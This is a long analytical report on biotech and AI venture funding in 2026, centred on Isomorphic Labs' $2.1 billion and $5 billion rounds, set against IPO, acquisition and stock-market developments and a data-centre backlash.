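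The two counts differ because BioPharma Dive follows a small group of investors. Its journalists began with lists of the busiest biotech venture firms, removed those that were mainly crossover investors, and ended up with 26 firms that often help to create companies. A round enters the database if at least one of the 26 took part, according to BioPharma Dive's *Biotech startups are built on venture capital. Track funding rounds here* (2024). BioCentury applies no such filter, so it also counts a small seed round from a regional fund or a large round from technology investors alone. Isomorphic's round probably qualifies for BioPharma Dive's database because GV took part. If Thrive and the sovereign funds had supplied all the money, BioPharma Dive's total might have been $7 billion.

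Two more counts help separate Isomorphic from the rest of the market. *H1 2026 Private Bio/Pharma Funding* (2026), by the data vendor BiopharmIQ, puts the first-half total at $20.3 billion. Its 366 events include 66 grants and some financings of undisclosed size, so they are not the same as BioCentury's 366 rounds. In *Large VC financings improve in H1 2026*, published by the trade publication BioWorld, Orelli (2026) counted only rounds of more than $100 million and found a total of just over $7.5 billion.

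| Count | First half of 2026 | Isomorphic's share | Change from first half of 2025 | Change without Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPharma Dive, rounds involving 26 firms | $9.1 billion | 23% | – | – |
| BioCentury, all disclosed rounds | just over $18 billion | about 11% | +22% | about +13% |
| BiopharmIQ, all private funding | $20.3 billion | 10% | +3% | about −5% |
| Orelli, rounds over $100 million | $7.5 billion | 28% | +23% | about −2% |

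The last column leaves out Isomorphic's rounds of $2.1 billion in 2026 and $600 million in 2025, assuming that each database counted both in full. Funding for the rest of the industry still grew in BioCentury's figures, at a little over half the headline rate, but not in the other two databases. The clearest example is BiopharmIQ's second quarter, when funding rose from $7.7 billion in 2025 to $9.24 billion in 2026 but would have fallen to about $7.1 billion without Isomorphic.

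Any growth in funding reached few additional companies. BioCentury counted 366 rounds in the first half of 2026, compared with 371 a year earlier and 663 in the first half of 2021. In the past decade, only the first half of 2017 had fewer. The median round grew to $23.7 million, just short of the 2021 record for a first half, and Isomorphic's round was about 89 times that size. The average was about $50 million, so a few very large rounds must have pulled it far above the median.

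### The other large rounds

Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round was larger than the next four biotech venture rounds of the first half of 2026 combined. BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026) lists those four as NewLimit ($435 million), Beeline Medicines ($426.3 million), Parabilis Medicines ($305 million) and Corxel Pharmaceuticals ($287 million), which total about $1.45 billion.

Three of these four had a drug in trials. Beeline started with five immunology drugs from Bristol Myers Squibb, the most advanced in Phase 2 for lupus. Parabilis was preparing the trials needed for approval of a cancer drug, and Corxel had a weight-loss pill in Phase 2. Cancer and immune diseases were the most popular fields overall, drawing a little more than $3.9 billion by BioPharma Dive's count. Cell and gene therapy companies were on pace to raise about $2 billion for the full year, similar to most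 years since 2022.

NewLimit resembles Isomorphic more closely. The Californian company is trying to treat ageing by changing the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and it designs its treatments with its own AI model, Ambrosia. It had not tested anything in people when it raised its Series C on 3 June, but it had a named lead candidate, an mRNA treatment meant to restore youthful function to old liver cells, and planned to start trials in 2027. Its investors could ask about a particular treatment, but they put in only about a fifth as much as Isomorphic's did.

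BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (31 July 2026) reported that AI companies closed seven of the 14 rounds of $200 million or more, though they made up only about 24% of the companies that disclosed a financing. If they also accounted for 24% of the 366 rounds, about one AI round in 13 reached $200 million, compared with one in 40 for other companies. AI companies raised at least 54% of the megaround money, counting Isomorphic's $2.1 billion and a minimum of $200 million for each of the other six.

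Yet the median AI round was smaller than the median for other biotechs. Aishvarya Agrawal of the consulting firm YCP India told S&P Global that AI biotechs raised $80 million to $90 million on average, and others $40 million to $50 million. Both can be true because a few very large rounds can double the average without changing the median much. A typical founder with an AI method therefore found it no easier to raise money than a founder without one, and perhaps harder.

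BioCentury classed a company as AI if it described AI or machine learning as a core part of its strategy. There were only 14 megarounds, so reclassifying one doubtful case would change the split to eight and six. Parabilis, for example, designs its peptides partly with AI, but its investors could also look at patients' responses to its leading drug.

### Stock markets and buyers return

Venture investors are more willing to buy shares when they can see how they will sell them. XBI, a fund that holds many small listed biotechs, rose about 30% in the first half of 2026, according to BiopharmIQ. Private companies took the opportunity to list. BioSpace counted 18 biotech IPOs by early July, compared with eight in all of 2025. BioPharma Dive, which again uses a narrower list, counted 13 that raised $4.5 billion in total. The median IPO raised almost $302 million, an unusually large amount, and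 most of the new shares were trading above their offer price at mid-year.

Kailera Therapeutics, which develops obesity drugs, raised $625 million in its April IPO, a record for the industry. Parabilis broke the record in June with $670 million, and could have received up to $770 million if the banks handling the sale took all the extra shares on offer, Boggs reported in *Parabilis takes top spot, pricing largest biopharma IPO at $670M*. Both listings went ahead despite the war in Iran and leadership upheaval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two reasons that Fierce Biotech's *'I wouldn't call it a blip'* (2026) gives for investors' doubts earlier in the year.

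These IPOs quickly rewarded investors in large private rounds. Kailera and Eikon Therapeutics had raised the two biggest US biotech rounds of 2025, $600 million and $400 million respectively, and both had gone public by the following spring. Eikon's IPO raised $381 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Parabilis listed five months after its last private round. For investors in companies like these, a megaround could be the last private round before an exit. As of May, Isomorphic had not announced any plans for an exit.

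Large IPOs continued through the summer. In August, Attovia Therapeutics raised $289 million and became the twelfth drug company of the year to raise at least $250 million in an IPO, a count close to the totals of the pandemic boom (Gardner, 2026, *Attovia adds to biotech IPO momentum with $289M offering*). By 19 October, 26 biopharma companies had raised $8.19 billion in US IPOs, according to Babu's (2026) Capsul News column, *Milestone Monday*.

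By then the new shares were doing worse. Babu found that offerings were shrinking and that many of the year's new listings had fallen below their IPO prices. Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reported that seven of the nine companies that listed in the US in October were biopharma companies, and that only two of those seven were above their offer price on 10 November. Lycia Therapeutics, which makes drugs that help the body destroy harmful proteins, was up 70%, and City Therapeutics was up about 2%. *Protein degrader specialist Lycia prices $318M IPO* (Wu, 2026) reported that Lycia had raised nearly $318 million, more than it first planned.

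Iambic Therapeutics, an AI drug designer, also listed that month but was not among the winners. Its IPO raised $150 million, according to *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (Wu, 2026). That was about half the median for the first half of the year. One company in a weak month is thin evidence, but Iambic's IPO suggests that stock market investors were less keen on AI drug design than Isomorphic's private backers.

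Biotech companies could still go public. Windward Bio raised $225 million in an IPO in the second week of November. Eluri (2026) reported in *Milestone Monday* that Mentari raised $490 million through a reverse merger, in which a private company becomes listed on the stock exchange by combining with a company that already is. At about the same time, ADARx Pharmaceuticals raised $602.5 million for three Phase 2 programmes, according to The Biotech Times' *ADARx raises $602.5m in IPO and lists on Nasdaq as ADRX* (2026). Offerings may have been shrinking on average, but investors would still fund a company with several drugs in mid-stage trials.

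Large drugmakers were buying too. BioPharma Dive counted 38 acquisitions in the first half of 2026, the fastest pace in at least seven years, and four of them cost more than $10 billion. BioCentury's *Biotech's historic M&A run rate* (2026) puts the total value of the half-year's deals above $135 billion. At that pace, the year's total would easily beat the record of $209.3 billion, set in 2014. BioWorld's figure for the half-year is $170.11 billion, but it measures deal value more broadly. Lanier's *June's $25.7B M&A haul caps biopharma's record-breaking first half* (2026) attributes $25.7 billion of June's $34.59 billion to acquisitions.

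When a drugmaker buys a startup for cash, the startup's venture investors pass most of the proceeds to the pension funds and universities that back them, which can then commit money to the next venture fund. Wu (2026), in *Forbion, a prominent biotech investor, raises $2.6B for a pair of venture funds*, reported that Forbion, a European firm, closed its largest fundraise in October with $2.6 billion for two funds. Isomorphic had raised four-fifths as much in a single round, while Forbion will spread its money over many companies and several years.

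### Why the youngest startups missed out

Very little of this reached new companies. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech's broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) reports that seed and Series A funding fell 15% from a year earlier to $4.4 billion in the first half, with fewer rounds than in any other first half in a decade. The $4.4 billion is only about twice what Isomorphic raised in May.

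The 15% fall probably overstates the change. New startups often work in secret and announce their first round long after they have the money, so early counts tend to rise later. A year earlier, BioCentury's *Seed and series A money up in 1H25* had put the first half of 2025 at $4.7 billion and warned that the figure might end up well above $5 billion. The 15% drop implies a revised 2025 figure of about $5.2 billion. The first published figure for 2026 is only 6% below the first published figure for 2025. It is also above the $3.9 billion to $4.3 billion that startups raised in the first halves of 2019, 2020 and 2024.

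Isomorphic's move from a Series A in 2025 (by HSBC's classification) to a Series B in 2026 did not cause the drop. BioCentury first counted $4.7 billion for 2025, and four rounds of at least $200 million made up 24% of that, or about $1.1 billion. Isomorphic's $600 million and three other rounds of at least $200 million would have come to at least $1.2 billion, so its round cannot have been one of the four.

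Other figures are consistent with BioCentury's, and some are worse. According to BiopharmIQ, early-stage funding fell 26%, to $3.97 billion. In the second quarter, Series A rounds raised $1.51 billion and seed rounds only $189 million. In Massachusetts, home to the largest cluster of US biotechs, the average seed round shrank to $4.65 million while the average Series A grew to nearly $80 million, according to the trade group MassBio (Wu, 2026, *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*). Venture funding in the state meanwhile rose 25%, to almost $3.5 billion.

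Even the Series A money did not all go to young companies. Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that many of the biggest Series A and B rounds came from companies founded five or more years earlier, some with drugs already in trials. Beeline's Series A, for example, paid for a drug that Bristol Myers Squibb had already begun testing in patients. Isomorphic was five years old when it raised its Series B.

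Time and risk explain much of investors' caution. Agrawal estimated that about 60% of drugs that enter Phase 1 go on to Phase 2. Suppose an investor who wants a return of 20% a year is comparing a company about to start Phase 1 with one about to start Phase 2. If the first company needs three years to reach Phase 2, each dollar invested in it must return 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as much to make up for the wait, and another 1.7 times as much (1 divided by 0.6) to make up for the chance of failure. Together that is almost three times as much. A seed-stage company carries the further risk that it never finds a molecule worth testing.

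High interest rates make the wait more expensive, and Agrawal named them, along with the sluggish IPO market of 2025, as reasons investors had moved towards Phase 2 drugs. The IPO market recovered in 2026, so a company in Phase 2 can list now. A startup that raises its seed round today will not be ready to list for years, and nobody knows whether the market will still be open then.

Investors had also found a quicter way to start a company, by buying the rights to an existing drug, often one discovered in China, and building a business around it. In December 2024, Corxel acquired the rights outside China to a weight-loss pill from Vincentage of Shanghai. By June 2026 it was presenting Phase 2 results in which patients lost up to 11.5% of their weight over 36 weeks. A startup that began with an academic discovery at the same time would probably still have been looking for a molecule. BioPharma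 Dive names cAMPfield Therapeutics and Solstice Oncology among the companies started this year around ready-made drugs. The threat of US restrictions on investment in Chinese drugs had not yet put investors off.

Founders' experience mattered as well. Ashwin Singhania of Ernst & Young told BioPharma Dive that seed money was scarcer than five years earlier, especially for first-time founders. His colleague Doreen Levine said that venture firms had the cash and the interest but were being "very judicious". If she is right, a further rise in total funding would not necessarily help new founders, because the shortage comes from investors' selectiveness rather than a lack of money.

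Singhania worried more about the longer run. Cuts at the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the academic biology in the US, could leave startups with fewer discoveries to build on, and the drug industry might not notice for a decade. Drugs bought from China could fill part of the gap. The number of drugs in development there grew 36.2% in a year and overtook Europe's, according to MassBio. But companies built on buying these drugs depend on others to take the early risk.

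Isomorphic faced most of the risks that kept investors away from other preclinical companies. It was an exception mainly because of the kind of company it was and who backed it, and Zercher thought the usual rules of biotech funding did not apply to it.

### The UK and the months after June

Isomorphic distorted the figures most in the UK. British biotechs raised £2.8 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to BioIndustry Association figures reported in pharmaphorum's *UK biotech financing shoots up, setting up "a record year"* (2026). Isomorphic accounted for £1.6 billion of that, or 57%. The association expected 2026 to be the best year since 2021.

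British biotech companies raised £270 million in the third quarter, 44% more than in the same quarter of 2025, even though venture funding for UK companies in general was falling (Barrie, 2026, *UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*). But the quarter was weak compared with earlier in the year. Subtracting the third quarter and Isomorphic from the £2.8 billion leaves about £930 million for the first two quarters, or an average of £465 million each. Even excluding Isomorphic, UK biotech funding had therefore dropped by about two-fifths from its pace in the first half.

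Third-quarter funding was also concentrated in a few companies. Basecamp Research, which trains AI models to design medicines, raised £104 million, and Draig Therapeutics and Mironid raised another £76 million between them. Seed funding totalled just £12 million across four deals.

Large rounds continued after June, and AI companies were again prominent. BioCentury's *Chai, AdvanCell each draw $315M+ megarounds* (2026) reports that Chai Discovery, which developed Chai-1, raised a $400 million Series C in July that valued the two-year-old company at $3.8 billion. Its newest model, Chai-3, designs antibodies from scratch, one of the tasks Isomorphic built IsoDDE to do. AdvanCell, which makes radioactive cancer drugs, raised at least $315 million the same week. Investors also funded less fashionable fields, and five companies working on brain diseases raised about $450 million within a few weeks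 in the autumn, according to Bell (2026) in *This week in charts*, a BioPharma Dive series.

Investors in British biotech had few ways to cash out at home. No British biotech had held an IPO for 17 quarters. Almost all of the £151 million that listed UK biotechs raised in the third quarter went to one company, Silence Therapeutics, which sold its shares on Nasdaq and soon afterwards received a $1.3 billion takeover offer from the German drugmaker Merck KGaA. Chris Molloy, the BIA's chief executive, complained that British science attracted expert investors from around the world but too few from Britain, so that most of the profits would go abroad. Isomorphic fits his description well, since the government's fund was the only British investor among the seven it named in May.

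## AI funding and the industry's troubles in autumn 2026

Biotech received only a small share of the money that investors put into private companies in 2026. KPMG (2026) counted $560.4 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first half of the year, about 30 times BioCentury's total for biotech. Most of it went to AI companies. Isomorphic is both a biotech and an AI company, so it could also approach AI investors, who were used to much larger rounds. By the time it announced its $5 billion round, however, those investors had seen two weeks of bad news. Jensen cited the fall of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, votes against data centres, and a selloff of technology shares.

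### Record sums for AI companies

KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports record investment of $332.9 billion in the first quarter, including $122 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Investment fell to $227.4 billion in the second quarter, with $105 billion coming from the ten largest rounds. The largest was $65 billion for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The next largest were $12 billion for the startup Project Prometheus and $7.4 billion for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Central News Agency's *KPMG 2026 Q2創投報告* (2026).

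The total fell by another quarter between July and September, to $170.9 billion. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reported that a few AI rounds again supplied much of the money. The total fell because no company matched the $65 billion Anthropic had raised in the second quarter. Without that round, investment would have risen about 5% from the second quarter to the third. KPMG's three quarterly figures add up to about $731 billion, so 2026 needed about $20 billion more to pass the annual record of $750.9 billion, set in 2021.

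Crunchbase, another data company, counted $159 billion in the third quarter. AI startups raised $102 billion of it, or 64%, up from 50% a year earlier. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the quarter, compared with 16 in the previous quarter. The largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data software company Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元* (2026) lists the data centre builder Crusoe ($3.9 billion), the French AI company Mistral (about $3.5 billion) and Elon Musk's tunnelling business, the Boring Company ($3 billion) among the others. Isomorphic was the first biotech to raise $5 billion in a venture round, but two AI companies had each raised that much in the third quarter.

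AI companies took an even larger share in the US, where they raised 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that went to startups in the first nine months of the year, according to *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026). All other American startups raised about $89 billion. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported that the global total for the same period was double that of a year earlier, but the number of deals fell 23% (Dominguez, 2026). Investors were making fewer but larger investments in AI, as they were in biotech.

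### Spending on data centres

The largest technology companies were spending on a similar scale. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Most of this was for data centres, their equipment and their energy. Some commitments are leases of up to 30 years, so not all the money is due soon.

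The same article reports that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than the cash their businesses brought in. This can happen even at a very profitable company, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years while the company pays for it at once. The company then has to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

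That matters to Isomorphic because Alphabet is both its parent and a repeated investor. Still, Isomorphic is a small expense for Alphabet. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion. Even if Alphabet had paid for the whole $5 billion round, it would have spent only about 2.4% of that amount.

Other builders were less able to absorb setbacks. Companies such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips and rent out access to them, had borrowed heavily to do so, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). They must repay their lenders even if a town refuses permission for the next building.

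### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were angry about utility costs and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*) and worried about land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

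The state elections could matter more than the local votes, especially in Texas, where Democrats had campaigned against the industry, because a developer that loses a vote in one town can try another. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, which was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. As a US senator, Talarico will have no vote on state taxes, but Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a halt to construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of both houses of Congress.

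Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, estimated that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they had planned in the US and face much longer regulatory delays on up to 20%. He still thought the industry's capital spending would easily exceed $1 trillion in 2027. His main change was to expect its growth to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Oreskovic reported that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said building in the US would be harder and every large data centre company was thinking about sites abroad. If they build there, Nvidia and other suppliers could keep many of the sales.

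### The selloff of 5 November

Investors first reacted to the elections by buying shares. *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points* (Conlon, Leask and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, rose more than 1,500 points on 4 November, its best day since April 2025. Shares in chipmakers and data centre companies fell that same day, and the selling spread the next day.

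The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed 5.5% lower on 5 November, and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%. Nvidia fell 9.3%. Micron and Sandisk, which make memory for data centres, fell 17.5% and 22.3%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies in the Nasdaq-100 lost $2.3 trillion in value. Kiplinger instead compares the day with April 2025, when new US tariffs caused an even larger one-day fall in the Nasdaq Composite. The 2020 comparison seems right for chipmakers, at least, because at midday their index was on course for its biggest loss since March of that year.

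The votes explain only part of the decline. The Nasdaq had peaked on 6 October and was almost 7% lower by the close on 4 November, so more than half of its fall from the peak came before the worst day. Chip shares had dropped sharply in mid-October, when Financial News reported an 11.6% slide in SOXX, a large semiconductor fund. David Bahnsen, an investment manager, told Kiplinger that prices had become "completely disconnected from reality". Micron's shares had tripled during the year and Sandisk's had quadrupled, so many of those who sold on 5 November were taking a profit.

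Investors also distinguished between kinds of AI company. Alphabet's shares fell only 2.2%, and those of AppLovin, which uses AI to sell mobile advertising, rose 31% after it reported good results. Companies that supply or run data centres lost the most. Isomorphic does neither, and a delay to a data centre in Texas would not obviously reduce the value of its drugs.

### Nvidia and its chief executive

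Separately, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 12 November that its co-founder and CEO, Jensen Huang, had resigned. For several weeks the press had been reporting on his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*).

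The affair also involved national security. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up there anyway. Tougher enforcement could cost Nvidia sales whoever runs it.

*It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% when trading opened that morning, then recovered to a loss of about 7%. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (AiSeek, 2026) gives a loss of 4.3% at the close, based on Chinese press reports. If the 4.3% figure is right, the shares fell less than half as much as on 5 November. Investors may have considered limits on data centres a bigger threat to Nvidia than the loss of its chief executive. But they had also had weeks to prepare for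 his departure, so the price probably already reflected some of the damage.

By Friday 13 November, the S&P 500 had regained more than half of what it lost on 5 November. On Monday 16 November, it fell 2% to 7,411.87 and the Nasdaq 2.5%, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 2% as Nasdaq Leads Broad Market Lower* (2026) reported. Isomorphic announced its round the next day.

Technology failures between 11 and 17 November drew further attention to AI. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, among others, and a network fault grounded flights across the US. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

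Nvidia's own business looked healthy. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 93% of the revenue. The quarter ended in late October, before the votes and the resignation, so the results show only that demand was strong until then, and any cancelled data centres would affect later quarters.

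Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he left. President Trump had personally intervened on his behalf, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate, apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The company's legal exposure remained hard to judge after the hearing because the senators planned to go on investigating.

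### Anthropic's stock market listing

Two days after Isomorphic's announcement, Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in the largest IPO in history and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June, when it raised $85.7 billion.

Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Investors who had bought in the IPO were then down about 1%, and those who had bought at the opening price had lost more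 than a quarter of their money in four trading days.

Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, so the lower share price matters more to private AI companies that hope to list later. Their investors will look at Anthropic when they estimate what an exit could bring. OpenAI, for example, was preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

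### Private funding after the selloff

Private companies kept raising money in November, though the evidence is patchy. Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Isomorphic and notes that the number of deals fell. Isomorphic's $5 billion was more than a third of the total. Without it, European companies would have raised about €7.5 billion, close to Tech.eu's figures for February (€7.8 billion) and March (€7.5 billion). That would make November an ordinary month, with no sign of a boom or a collapse.

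The American figures look weaker. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 24 US rounds worth $5.8 billion in the week to 7 November, 27 worth $4 billion the following week, and 23 worth $1.1 billion in the week to 21 November. The average listed round thus shrank from about $240 million to less than $50 million in two weeks. But the lists include only selected rounds, and one or two very large ones could account for most of the difference.

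Investors usually spend weeks or months negotiating a large round, so many of the deals that companies announced in November, quite possibly including Isomorphic's, would have been well advanced before 5 November. If the selloff made venture investors more cautious, the effect would show up mostly in the funding totals for early 2027.

### Markets in early December

On 20 November, the S&P 500 fell 3.7% in the stock market's worst day since the post-election selloff. The index closed more than 10% below its 6 October record, and the Nasdaq fell below its level at the start of the year, according to Troise and Veiga (2026) in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*. Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the next week was the market's best in more than a year. Both indexes were still on track for their worst November since 2008. Reuters' *Wall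 Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) blamed fears of tougher AI regulation under the Democrats and the prospect of high interest rates.

Prices fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle's shares reached their lowest level in more than three years. For the indexes, though, a month of violent swings had led almost nowhere:

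| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (Nasdaq's high) | 27,600 | – |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 7,353 |
| 16 November | – | 7,412 |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 7,298 |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 7,297 |

The Nasdaq was 12% below its October high on 4 December but only 0.5% below its close on 5 November. The losses were concentrated in technology. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell on 4 December, and healthcare shares held up better than the market.

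Interest rates were also a worry. The US government was paying about 5% a year to borrow for ten years, and traders put the chance of another Federal Reserve rate increase in December at roughly 95%. High rates hurt AI companies that are spending now in the hope of earning later, just as they hurt preclinical drug companies.

OpenAI's revenue was the clearest sign that the industry's trouble might extend beyond share prices and politics. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter. Xinhua linked the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The industry's total revenue may still have been growing if customers were choosing a rival's model instead. But if they were spending less on AI altogether, that was a much bigger problem for the companies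 building data centres than the votes of 3 November.

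## The $5 billion round of November 2026

Isomorphic was discussing its next round less than five months after announcing the Series B. On 8 October, Bloomberg reported early talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* that the report did not give the size of the deal or name any investors.

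On 4 November, Bloomberg reported firmer figures of about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, writes that Bloomberg's sources warned that the financing had not closed and the details could change. Two days earlier, Jaderberg had told a Bloomberg conference in London that Isomorphic's drug work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings".

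Isomorphic announced the $5 billion Series C on 17 November. Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led it. Andreessen Horowitz also invested for the first time, along with several others that Isomorphic did not name. All the earlier investors took part: Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, Thrive, MGX, Temasek and the UK government's fund. Isomorphic described Alphabet's contribution only as "continued significant investment".

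Greenoaks and Sequoia had no earlier stake to protect, unlike Thrive in May, so the price they accepted is better evidence of what an outsider would pay. Sequoia already knew the company, having published an interview with Jaderberg in 2025. Isomorphic said the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it took, but did not say how much more.

The company plans to spend the money on IsoDDE, on research into how diseases work, and on its own and its partners' drug programmes. It also wants to build up its staff and systems for clinical trials. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the aim was "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", covering nearly every type of drug (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). If a drug costs $2 billion to bring to approval, $5 billion pays for two or three. Developing hundreds a year would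 therefore require far lower costs per drug, or partners to pay for most of the trials.

Isomorphic almost certainly did not run out of money in the six months after May. It would have to spend about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 16 times its estimated loss in 2024, to use up in five years the $7.1 billion it raised in 2026. It gave no budget in November either.

Hassabis may also have had more time for the company by then. 刘 (2026) reports in *当AI开始“造药”* that he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to concentrate on long-term AI strategy, AI's effects on society, and Isomorphic. But Dina, in an article of 5 November, still describes him as running DeepMind.

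### What a $50 billion valuation would mean

Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, how much each investor paid, or the ownership terms, according to EconoTimes' *Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion to Advance AI Drug Programs* (2026). Some later coverage, such as 虎嗅网's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), gives the valuation as $50 billion and credits Bloomberg. But Bloomberg got that figure from people describing the deal while it was still open, and its article on the day of the announcement said the company had not disclosed a valuation.

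If $50 billion is the post-money valuation, the company was worth $45 billion before the round and the investors bought 10% of it. If it is the pre-money valuation, the company was worth $55 billion afterwards and they bought about 9%. Dina's wording, that the round "would put" the valuation at about $50 billion, fits the post-money reading slightly better.

Isomorphic's valuation had risen sharply since March 2025, when BioSpace put it at nearly $1.8 billion after the company's first outside round. Part of the $45 billion belongs to investors who bought new shares in the May 2026 round. If Isomorphic was worth $10 billion to $20 billion after that round, the shares that existed in March 2025 would account for $36 billion to $40 billion, or 20 to 22 times their value less than 20 months earlier. Isomorphic has not confirmed either the $1.8 billion or the $45 billion valuation.

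A private valuation also tends to overstate what a company is worth, because it multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, and the newest shares often carry extra rights. The most common is a liquidation preference, which lets their owners recover what they paid before other shareholders receive anything from a sale. If the Series C investors have this right and someone later buys Isomorphic for $10 billion, a fifth of its Series C valuation, those investors would get back their full $5 billion and everyone else would share the remaining $5 billion. Investors with that protection can pay more than they would for ordinary shares. Whether the Series C has such a clause is not public.

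Alphabet's remaining stake is also uncertain. *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* (Buntz, 2026) reported in August, after the Series B, that Alphabet still controlled at least 75% of the shares and votes. That is the top band in the UK register of company owners, and the London company has only one direct shareholder. The figure may therefore reflect control of that company and be of little use for estimating how much of a parent company outsiders own.

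If Alphabet owned exactly 75% of the whole business before the round, raising $5 billion at a $50 billion post-money valuation would have cut its stake to 67.5% if it bought none of the new shares, or 72.5% if it bought half. It would have had to invest $3.75 billion to stay at 75%, but would have kept a comfortable majority even if it invested nothing.

### Did the price reflect the market's troubles?

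Jensen wrote that Isomorphic's investors "appear unfazed" by the turmoil in AI. Most of that turmoil came after they had started negotiating, and some came after the press had reported a price.

| Date in 2026 | Isomorphic | Markets and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | – | The Nasdaq reaches its high |
| 8 October | Bloomberg reports talks at $40 billion to $50 billion | – |
| 3 November | – | Voters back 40 of 41 local measures against data centres |
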